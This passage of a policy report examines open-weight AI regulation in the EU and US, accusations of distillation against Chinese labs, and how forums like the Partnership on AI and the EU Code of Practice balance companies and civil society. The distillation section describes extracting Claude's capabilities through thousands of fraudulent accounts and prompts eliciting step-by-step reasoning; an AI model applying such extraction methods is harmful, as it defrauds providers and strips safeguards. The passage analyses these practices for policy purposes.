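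The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of a model above this threshold must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. The provider can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing it.

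A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the weights in use multiplied by the tokens of training text. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴*

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the computing power set as the European threshold. V3 was the basis for R1, the reasoning model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. An efficient developer can therefore publish a strong model and keep the exemption unless the Commission steps in, while a developer that uses enough computing power to cross the threshold must meet the full set of duties.

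Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model legally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Most companies that adapt a model use far less.

Both camps lobbied over the EU AI Act. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had asked officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In July, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and several other organisations asked for duties that open-source projects could meet. That autumn, Mistral, with support from the French government, opposed strict rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI and Mistral disagreed about openness, but both wanted lighter duties for the kind of model they sold.

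### California's duty for modified copies

California tried a different approach in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the model down. They would also have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

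The trouble came from derivatives, which included unmodified copies and copies that somebody else had fine-tuned. A modified model became another company's responsibility only if that company had spent more than $10 million on further training, using a very large amount of computing power. If a criminal had spent $50,000 training the safeguards out of a published model, the original developer would have had to show in court that it had taken reasonable care.

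Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, written by members of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that the bill would have required open-source developers to monitor and control what others did with their models. This overstates the final version. Wiener had amended the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, and reasonable care at the time of release is a lighter duty than continuous monitoring. But the firm had a point about the uneven burden. A closed laboratory could show that it watched for misuse and shut down accounts, while an open-weight developer would have had to persuade a court that it was reasonable to publish a model knowing that it could do nothing about misuse afterwards.

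Companies from both camps opposed California's SB 1047, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

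A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires developers above the same computing threshold to publish a report with each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The nonprofit in the invented example would never have to write this framework, however capable its model became. The law does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, or hold them responsible for modified copies. It also started work on a public computing cluster for researchers.

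Andreessen Horowitz's writers blame proposals like SB 1047 for the lead Chinese open models now have, arguing that regulatory uncertainty discouraged American developers. It may have discouraged some, but the bill never became law, and American laboratories had a simpler reason to keep their best weights private, since they could sell access to the models.

### The American testing framework of August 2026

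In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme for reviewing the most advanced models before release. Officials presented the framework to companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. People briefed there told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It also says that nothing in it should restrict open models after release.

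Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, as did Bloomberg in a report carried by The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The accounts agree, but they rely on unnamed people. The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The exemption may also be temporary. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the August meeting said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

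A participating laboratory can submit a model for a review of up to 30 days. During the review, it has to keep the model in a secure environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated, a full review takes up about a quarter of the time the laboratory has to sell its model before a free equivalent appears. Developers of open-weight models don't face this delay.

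Even so, some open-weight developers dislike the exemption. Nolan reports that they fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and that companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. How much the exemption hurts them depends on the customer. A bank with a long purchasing checklist may insist on a reviewed model, while a start-up that wants cheap tokens probably won't. Open-weight developers would be better off if they could choose to waive the exemption and submit a model.

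Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, similarly complains that open-source developers were mostly absent when officials previewed the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, so they know what the government looks for and can prepare, while their smaller competitors have to guess. A coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

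The exemption was a defeat for Amodei, who had asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models. It also left out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The companies behind the July letter on open weights got most of what they wanted from this framework, though others in Washington were still considering restrictions. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a flexible framework, saying a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process.

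Europe and the United States treat the strongest open models in opposite ways. A European exemption for open models ends when a model becomes powerful enough to pose systemic risk. The American framework, as people have described it, would leave an open model untested even if it were the most capable in the world. But Nvidia and Meta, which publish weights, still face the cost of the external auditors they accepted under the White House Accord.

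### Distillation

Stanford researchers demonstrated distillation cheaply in March 2023. They paid less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions with answers, then used these to fine-tune the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did. The researchers allowed only non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build a competing model.

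In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude on a far larger scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The accounts allegedly worked through resellers and mixed their requests with ordinary traffic. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

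According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A developer can use such text to teach a weaker model how to reason as well as what to answer. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic took as a sign that DeepSeek was training its models to avoid those subjects.

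Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba, which Alibaba denied, involved nearly twice as many exchanges as its accusations against the other three companies combined. Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, reports that the alleged aim was to give Alibaba's Qwen models some of the abilities of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted cyber model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The radio station WDEZ reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi.

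In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce responded by flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and also called distillation a widespread practice in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Both statements could be true if Chinese companies distil only their own models or each other's.

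Outsiders cannot settle whether the accusations are true. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, account data, patterns of use and what other firms had seen on their own services. Anthropic holds most of this evidence and competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges indicates the scale of the effort but doesn't measure how much a model improved. Still, the accusations are detailed enough to be more than a vague complaint about a competitor's success.

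Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, and frontier laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The July letter also defended it but left room for action against unlawful extraction. Townhall compares distillation to scientists learning from earlier discoveries and would punish fraud and breach of contract, but not the learning. Almost everyone in the dispute thus opposes fake accounts and does not want to ban distillation, but they disagree about who should bear the burden of a rule.

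A closed laboratory could check its customers' identities more carefully, at its own expense, but this would annoy honest customers. The government could sanction a company that distils another company's model without permission. If it also restricted the resulting model, much of the burden would shift to people who had no part in distilling Claude. Anysphere might have to rebuild a product if officials ruled that the Moonshot model underneath it contained stolen work. Cloud hosts would have to withdraw models their customers depend on, and every open-weight developer might have to prove where its training examples came from.

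The laboratories want the strongest of these rules because they sell their models' answers. Much of the open camp gains from distillation even without doing it, since American hosts and start-ups can use the weights that Chinese developers publish. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop the practice. If he is right, a strict rule would burden law-abiding developers and leave the closed laboratories with nearly the same competitors.

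### Two attempts at a bargain

H.R. 10152, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would help American open models while asking little of their developers. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it on 27 August 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities*), and a House subcommittee passed it five days later. The Department of Commerce would look for barriers to the use of American open models and try to remove them. It would also assess models from China and other adversaries for security, censorship and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

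The bill gives something to both camps. American open-weight developers get official support, and closed laboratories get public reports on the weaknesses of their cheapest foreign competitors. It avoids the harder questions of mandatory tests before release and a rule on distillation, neither of which appears in Evans's summary. It also doesn't support open source in general, because only models from American developers qualify. Mistral would get no help even if it published everything. *GT Voice*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, called this a double standard. The newspaper represents China's side of the rivalry, but the bill does treat the same licence differently depending on whether the developer granting it is American.

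The Manhattan Institute's proposal would require more of the laboratories, which would have to release open-weight models on a schedule in return for antitrust protection. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. It also says that the leading laboratories keep even older models private, partly because they fear distillation.

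The schedule might cost a laboratory less than it seems. If open competitors are about four months behind and the schedule let the laboratory publish its models after six months, customers could usually find something as good elsewhere by then. The laboratory would still lose income from customers who had stayed with the old model out of habit, and competitors could study the weights for clues about its newer models. Nvidia and the cloud hosts would gain business without paying for it.

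The laboratories would also get less in return than it seems, if OpenAI is right that they need no waiver to discuss safety. A laboratory that can already share warnings about distillation has little reason to trade its weights for the right to do so. It would value permission to coordinate a slowdown more, but the institute offers protection for security work instead.

### Which disputes money could settle

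Money could largely settle the dispute over who pays for tests. In the invented example, the laboratory would pay nearly $10 million a year towards testing the nonprofit's model under the equal percentage. It might agree to this in exchange for a faster review. If the extra money paid for enough staff to cut the review from 30 days to 15, the laboratory would recover about $41 million in sales.

Governments could also pay a laboratory to publish an older model that had passed its tests, or fund a university to train an open one, as Switzerland did. Either would be expensive, but the laboratory would be free to refuse, and governments would not have to settle the argument about antitrust law first.

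A licence fee could settle part of the distillation dispute. A laboratory could charge a higher price per token for the right to train on its models' answers, and an American or European open-weight developer could pay it and publish the resulting weights. They would haggle over the price, because publishing the weights lets everyone else benefit from a licence that one company bought. A fee would not settle the dispute with Chinese developers. Anthropic bars them from its service and argues that distilled models without safeguards could end up in military and surveillance systems, so it would still object even if Moonshot offered to pay the full price.

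Payment also does little to help a developer that is liable for modified copies of its model. Insurance could cover some claims, but no insurer could cap the harm from a biological attack, and the developer could not find and correct every copy on any budget. A liability rule for modified copies must define what counts as reasonable care on the day of release, or it will in effect forbid publication.

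Compensation would also not settle whether to publish a model with a new and dangerous ability. A laboratory that expects the weights to help someone make a weapon would still oppose publication if it became profitable, and a grant would not satisfy an open-source nonprofit that objects to a few companies holding such power privately. Both would want a part in the decision, but the August 2026 framework gave that decision to officials working from a text that only invited companies had seen.

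## Who gets a seat, a vote and the means to take part

A forum can seat every group and still leave most of them with little influence. Others may choose their representatives or draft proposals before they arrive. They may lack the votes to block a proposal or the money to attend meetings. If they leave in protest, their departure may have little effect on the remaining members.

### Admission and selection at the Partnership on AI

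For ten years, the Partnership on AI has tried to balance companies and nonprofits. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016, and Apple joined the board the following January. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who helped set it up, said the founders wanted "a deep sense of a democratic process", according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*.

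An organisation can apply to join Partnership on AI at any time and, unlike members of the Frontier Model Forum, doesn't need to train frontier models. The board must approve every application, and it has admitted a wide range of groups. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the partners, along with the Allen Institute for AI, the Mozilla Foundation, Creative Commons and the Wikimedia Foundation. It does not list Anthropic or Hugging Face.

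Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. Its *Transparency and Governance* says the board began with six of each, with Google and DeepMind taking turns in one seat. After about five years, the board changed the bylaws. It planned to grow to 18 directors, opened the company seats to firms other than the founders and kept the equal split, according to Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. A nominations committee, then chaired by Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, helped find the new directors.

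The governance page doesn't describe any election among the partners. So although a professor on the board brings an academic's experience, other academics did not choose her and can't replace her.

The balance also depends on how the organisation classifies its directors. Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, which predates some recent appointments, lists 18 directors. If OpenAI counts as a company and the BBC as a public-benefit body, nine directors come from companies and nine from other organisations. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) described OpenAI as a nonprofit when Dario Amodei joined the board from there in January 2017. A nonprofit foundation still controls OpenAI's business, and classifying OpenAI as a nonprofit for that reason would change the count to eight directors from companies and ten from other organisations.

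None of the 18 came from a body devoted mainly to open-source AI, although Meta, IBM, Google and OpenAI have all published model weights. But the chair comes from outside the laboratories. According to Partnership on AI's announcement, Jatin Aythora of the BBC succeeded Jerremy Holland of Apple as chair in 2026, with vice-chairs from Capital One and the AI Equity Lab.

Directors approve the organisation's budget and overall strategy but do not decide what its individual projects conclude. A director from a company therefore cannot block an unwelcome recommendation, nor can a director from a nonprofit insist on one.

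### Money and the agenda

Companies in the Partnership on AI pay a yearly contribution for membership, while nonprofit and public bodies pay no dues, according to *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025). Leibowicz worked on the Partnership projects that she studies. The organisation treats its main corporate funding as general support, so a company cannot pay for a particular study and expect a say in the result. But a company can give less the following year if it dislikes the results.

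Companies provided 53% of Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025, and philanthropy provided 47%. Its US tax return, *2024 990 form* (2026), shows revenue of $9.0 million and expenses of $8.4 million in 2024, after a shortfall of about $1.5 million in 2023. The organization ended 2024 with net assets of $7.2 million, enough for about ten months of spending. It could probably survive losing one large funder, but it would have to shrink if most of the companies left.

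Foundation funding reduces this dependence. Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 in May from Humanity AI, a philanthropic fund whose founding partners include the Ford and Mozilla foundations. That would cover about 6% of a year's expenses at the 2024 level. But foundations have their own aims, and the board roster includes a Ford Foundation employee.

Partnership on AI gained 13 partners in 2025 and started a European steering committee, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. In October 2026 it welcomed eight more partners that work on mental health and well-being. The work it highlighted for 2025 covered AI-generated media, workers, discrimination, the use of AI in business and the documentation of large models, but not whether developers should publish frontier weights. A forum can admit both camps and avoid their main dispute by working on other subjects.

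Companies can also set the agenda by building something before a forum discusses it. Google released its Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, which Google's charitable arm funded, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) report that about 150 organisations adopted the protocol without the usual review by an open standards body, despite concerns about privacy and security. Most of those concerns came from people inside the AI industry. Faveri and colleagues suggest that civil society groups may have lost the staff and public platforms they needed to raise such concerns.

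A rights group that joined a working group on the protocol a year later could propose amendments, but companies would already have built products on the original design.

### Access Now's resignation

The digital-rights organisation Access Now joined the Partnership on AI in 2019 and resigned on 13 October 2020. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Access Now had hoped to influence companies, but it did not find that the Partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

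Access Now also objected to the publications that came out of the search for agreement. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, but members disagreed so deeply on such questions that the publications were of little use to a group with firm positions.

The Partnership on AI had published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) noted that two members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of the technology. Three others, the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported bans. Nonprofit, civic and rights groups made up over half of the membership, but their majority gave them little advantage because the organisation looked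 for consensus.

Terah Lyons, then its executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that her organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had already made some incremental changes, citing Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a competition to detect deepfakes. She also said work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, which she declined to name. On facial recognition, she said the organisation decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

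Two years was a short time to change companies as large as Amazon. But nobody outside could check the unnamed examples, and the organisation had shown that it could take a firm position when it opposed using algorithms to assess defendants before trial. VentureBeat added that the organisation rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so Access Now's supporters could hardly tell whether Access Now had argued for a ban and lost, or had never had the chance to argue for one.

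Access Now paid no dues, so its departure cost the organisation no income. It could only publish its reasons and stop lending the organisation its reputation. Civil society groups have walked out of US government and web-standards processes for similar reasons. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, all members in 2020, are also missing from the 2025 list of partners, with no reason given. The ACLU, Article 19 and the AI Now Institute are still on it.

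A laboratory's threat to resign would worry the other members more, because the forum would lose the laboratory's contribution and they would be writing rules for a company that no longer had to follow them.

### The US AI Safety Institute Consortium

In February 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, launched a consortium to support its new AI Safety Institute. More than 200 organisations joined at the start, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face, along with universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments. The consortium therefore included both large laboratories and open-source advocates, as well as many of their critics.

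Each member signed a research agreement with NIST and could contribute expertise to five working groups. Leibowicz describes one on AI-generated content, including ways to trace its origin and label it. Members could propose methods and comment on drafts, but they did not vote on the guidance. NIST published it under its own name, and no company had to follow it.

This arrangement made the large membership manageable because 200 organisations did not have to agree on a text. But the members had no control over the consortium's purpose. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had given NIST much of its work on AI. Faveri and colleagues describe a wider shift in American policy from "AI safety" to "AI security", which they feared would reduce attention to safety, fairness and bias.

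In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement. The new version removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills NIST wanted from them, and it dropped the work on labelling AI-generated content. NIST asked them instead to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". A university team that had joined to study discrimination could sign the new terms or leave. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

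An elected government is entitled to change its priorities, and a forum that depends on one government must expect this after an election. The forum's members could protect their work with a charter that only they can amend, but they would also need independent funding, because a government that dislikes the charter can stop paying.

### Twelve seats and seven votes

Suppose a new forum has 12 seats. The laboratories hold six, open-source groups hold three, and academia and civil society share the other three. Each of the three groups votes as a bloc, and a proposal needs seven votes to pass.

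The laboratories have half the seats, but this understates their power. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power that shows why. Imagine that the blocs come out in favour of a proposal one after another. The bloc that brings the total to seven or more casts the deciding vote. Three blocs can join in six possible orders:

| First | Second | Third | Running total | Deciding bloc |
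|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Open source | Academia and civil society | 6, 9, 12 | Open source |
| Laboratories | Academia and civil society | Open source | 6, 9, 12 | Academia and civil society |
| Open source | Laboratories | Academia and civil society | 3, 9, 12 | Laboratories |
| Open source | Academia and civil society | Laboratories | 3, 6, 12 | Laboratories |
| Academia and civil society | Laboratories | Open source | 3, 9, 12 | Laboratories |
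| Academia and civil society | Open source | Laboratories | 3, 6, 12 | Laboratories |

The laboratories cast the deciding votes in four of the six possible voting orders, so they have two thirds of the voting power. The other two blocs have one sixth each, although each holds a quarter of the seats. Those two blocs have only six votes together, so they can pass nothing without the laboratories. The laboratories need only one of them, and can offer a concession to whichever asks for less.

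If each bloc had four seats, any two would have eight votes and could pass a proposal. The second bloc to join would always provide the deciding votes. Each bloc comes second in two of the six orders in which the three blocs could join, which gives it one third of the power.

The forum could also keep the original seats and require every bloc to agree. The last bloc to join would then decide the outcome. Each bloc comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each would again have one third of the voting power, however many seats it held.

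Equal power through a veto has a cost, because one group can stop everything. Suppose each bloc has a 60% chance of supporting any given proposal, independently of the others. The results would be:

| Rule | Laboratories' power | Power of each other bloc | Proposals that pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6, 3 and 3 seats, seven votes needed | 2/3 | 1/6 | 50% |
| 4 seats each, seven votes needed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 65% |
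| Every group must agree | 1/3 | 1/3 | 22% |

Deadlock favors groups that like current practice. Developers can keep publishing open weights until the forum agrees on a test for them, and the laboratories can keep choosing their own audits until it agrees on outside ones. A group that benefits from the delay loses little by using its veto, and it can demand something unrelated in return for its consent. The forum could limit this problem by allowing a veto only when a rule would make it impossible for a group's members to do their work.

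A smaller change would be to add an independent chair with one vote. Seven votes would still be a majority of the 13, but the other blocs and the chair could reach seven without the laboratories. The four voters can join a coalition in 24 different orders, and the laboratories complete the majority in 12 of them, so their share of the power would fall from two thirds to a half. The chair would have one sixth, the same as a group with three seats, so the groups would fight over who appoints the chair.

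The calculation treats every order as equally likely and every bloc as united. In practice, laboratories disagree, as Meta does with Google and OpenAI over common rules. If the two smaller blocs always voted together, their combined power would rise from a third to half, but that would require a company such as Nvidia and a group such as Access Now to agree on every vote.

### Who could speak for open source

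The three open-source seats are the hardest to fill. A laboratory's chief executive can promise to delay a model, and employees who disagree can't release it themselves. A trade union can bargain for its members because they have elected its officers and share an employer. Most contributors to open-source AI have never voted for a common representative, and they live in many countries and work for rival companies, for universities or independently.

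Open-source contributors can also leave without giving up the work. If the maintainers of an open model agree in the forum to remove its ability to attack software, any contributor who objects can copy the earlier weights and code and continue the project under a new name, which programmers call forking. No representative can therefore guarantee that a project's contributors will respect an agreement. In the voting example, the open-source bloc could vote for a rule that it has no way to make its own side follow.

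Each existing organisation represents only part of the open-source side. The Open Source Initiative can defend its definition of open-source AI, but it does not direct the people who train models, and even its supporters dispute its mandate. In its 2025 board election, it excluded two candidates who wanted to withdraw the definition, because they had not signed its board agreement in the required form. Hugging Face can speak as a platform that hosts models, and the Linux Foundation can speak for its projects, though much of the foundation's income comes from large companies. Mistral and Nvidia can each represent their own interests.

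An election would not easily settle who gets a seat, because somebody would have to decide who may vote. One vote for each person who has contributed code would favour companies that pay hundreds of engineers to contribute. One vote for each published model would reward people who upload many slight variations. Neither method would give a vote to a hospital or small business that uses an open model but never contributes to it.

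The forum could instead divide the three seats by interest. One could go to a company that publishes weights, one to a nonprofit that wants full disclosure of data and methods, and one to the people who maintain or use open models. Each member could then argue for a known position without claiming to speak for everyone. If companies such as Nvidia, IBM and Mistral took all three, companies would control nine of the 12 seats.

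### What companies do with outside advice

A seat also matters less if companies treat participation as market research. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared what guidance asks companies to do with what their staff report. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the Partnership on AI, governments and rights groups, then surveyed 130 people who build AI systems and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each.

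Of the 29 organisations, 26 wanted participation to shift decision-making power towards the people AI affects. Among the survey respondents, 11% gave this as a reason for involving people, while 58% wanted to understand people's needs and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use.

Most of them (58%) had involved typical users. While 32% said that their system affected people who do not use it, only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said that it affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. For example, a company that builds software to screen job applicants might consult the recruiters who buy it but never speak to an applicant.

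Companies also tended to involve outsiders late. The most common methods, testing a prototype (42%) and testing whether people could use the product easily (41%), both come after the company has chosen its aim. None of the ten interviewees described setting a system's objectives together with its users or other affected people. Eight said outsiders' input could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

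Kallina and colleagues drew on a limited sample. They recruited 99 of the survey respondents through a paid research platform, and their interviewees were mostly men in the United Kingdom. The study covered AI products in general, so it cannot show how OpenAI or Mistral behaves. Its recruitment notices also mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who already cared about it, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

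The study concerns product development, but a forum would repeat the same mistake if it showed outsiders only finished drafts. Kallina and colleagues think companies are unlikely to change on their own and recommend legal incentives for them to involve affected people from the start.

### Time, travel, expertise and secrecy

Even if a forum invites everyone early, most contributions will come from organizations with enough staff time to take part. If each of the Agentic AI Foundation's seven working groups met for an hour every two weeks and required two hours of reading beforehand, following them all would take about 42 hours a month, more than a full working week. A large laboratory could send a different specialist to each group, but a charity with one policy officer would have to choose one or two and would learn about decisions in the others afterwards.

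Travel adds to the cost of taking part. In 2025 Partnership on AI took part in events in Paris, Kigali and Singapore and gathered its partners in San Francisco. Holding meetings in several regions spreads the burden more fairly than always meeting in California, but a small group still can't attend them all. Online meetings are cheaper, but someone always has to join in the middle of the night, and companies may still settle matters privately in person.

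Faveri and colleagues report that many corporate funders reduced or ended their support for civil society groups in 2025, while US foundations and the groups they fund came under political pressure. A forum could pay nonprofit members for their time and travel, preferably from a pooled fund like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues want for supervisors.

Funding does not immediately give nonprofit members technical expertise. A disability charity may know how a benefits system fails its clients but be unable to judge whether a laboratory has tried hard enough to remove a model's safeguards during testing, while the laboratory's delegate may have designed the test. University researchers could provide some of the missing expertise, but many of them rely on computing power from the same companies, and committee work does little for an academic career. The forum could employ technical staff who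 answer to the nonprofit members and explain drafts to them before votes.

Members who handle working jailbreaks or unreleased models will also have to sign confidentiality agreements. A laboratory's lawyers can review the agreement in an afternoon, but a small nonprofit may have to hire a lawyer. A company's delegate can usually discuss a secret with colleagues who have signed the same agreement, while an open-source delegate cannot consult the project's contributors. An academic who learns the secret may be unable to publish research that draws on it.

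A broad confidentiality agreement would also weaken a member's threat to leave. Access Now was free to publish its reasons for resigning, but a member bound to keep every discussion secret could announce only that it had left. The agreement should therefore cover dangerous technical details and commercial secrets, for as long as they need protection, and leave members free to disclose how they voted and why.

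## Does including academia and civil society change outcomes?

A list of participants doesn't show whether including academia and civil society in a forum made any difference, but a change in the text of a rule, in what companies do, or in what happens to people would count as evidence.

Researchers also have to compare each change with what would have happened anyway. For example, a draft safety test might let developers of open-weight models leave their safeguards on. A university group asks the drafters to require testers to remove the safeguards, and the next draft does. The group may have caused the change, but the drafters may have already planned it, or two companies may have asked for the same thing. The evidence for the group's influence is stronger if companies opposed the change and the drafters gave the group's reasons for it. Even then, a company that adopts the test may already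 have been testing its models without safeguards.

Outsiders can also have influence that leaves no record. A company that knows a rights group will read its proposals may drop a weak one before anyone drafts it.

### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the best-documented AI case, because its drafters published three drafts and a final text. The EU's AI Act sets out developers' duties in general terms, and the Code describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the European Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

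Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Their four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society attended the opening meeting online on 30 September 2024.

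The timetable favoured organisations with staff to spare. The experts published the first draft on 14 November and took written comments for two weeks. They received 354 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and published the second draft three weeks after the deadline. To read every submission in that time, they had to average about 17 a day while rewriting the text.

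Companies that develop models also met the chairs in separate workshops. The European Commission had announced these workshops at the start, explaining that the Code was mainly addressed to these companies, and had promised to share minutes with all participants. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the AI Act gives developers the leading role and other groups a supporting one.

In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this arrangement had weakened the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which draws on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with participants, reports that about 30 companies were invited to the workshops, half of them American. They included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Hugging Face and Mistral, so part of the open camp had the same access as the closed laboratories.

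About 350 other organisations could take part only through working groups, large plenary meetings and written comments. They submitted questions in advance through an online service and voted on them, and the Commission's AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write to each other during meetings. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council copied names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Several sources told the campaigners that the promised minutes never arrived.

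Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. His statement fairly describes the written consultations but not the separate workshops, which the Commission itself had announced. The organisers added a workshop for civil society after the third draft, but Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said they told attendees to expect only minor changes.

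The two campaign groups also planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. In *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Kroet (2025) reports that one of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and that another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest, although they could be a political problem.

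*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access towards the end of the process. Such access makes influence more likely, but only the drafts can show whether the companies got what they wanted.

### What changed between the drafts

The change that is easiest to trace concerns large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft listed it as a systemic risk, which developers would have to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft each asked governments to have it moved to the draft's weaker category of additional risks to consider, and the third draft moved it there. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two companies had used identical wording.

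Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament objected. The members urged the Commission to reject any code that failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The chairs had a legal reason for the change, because the AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, replied that larger models can make discrimination worse. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against it.

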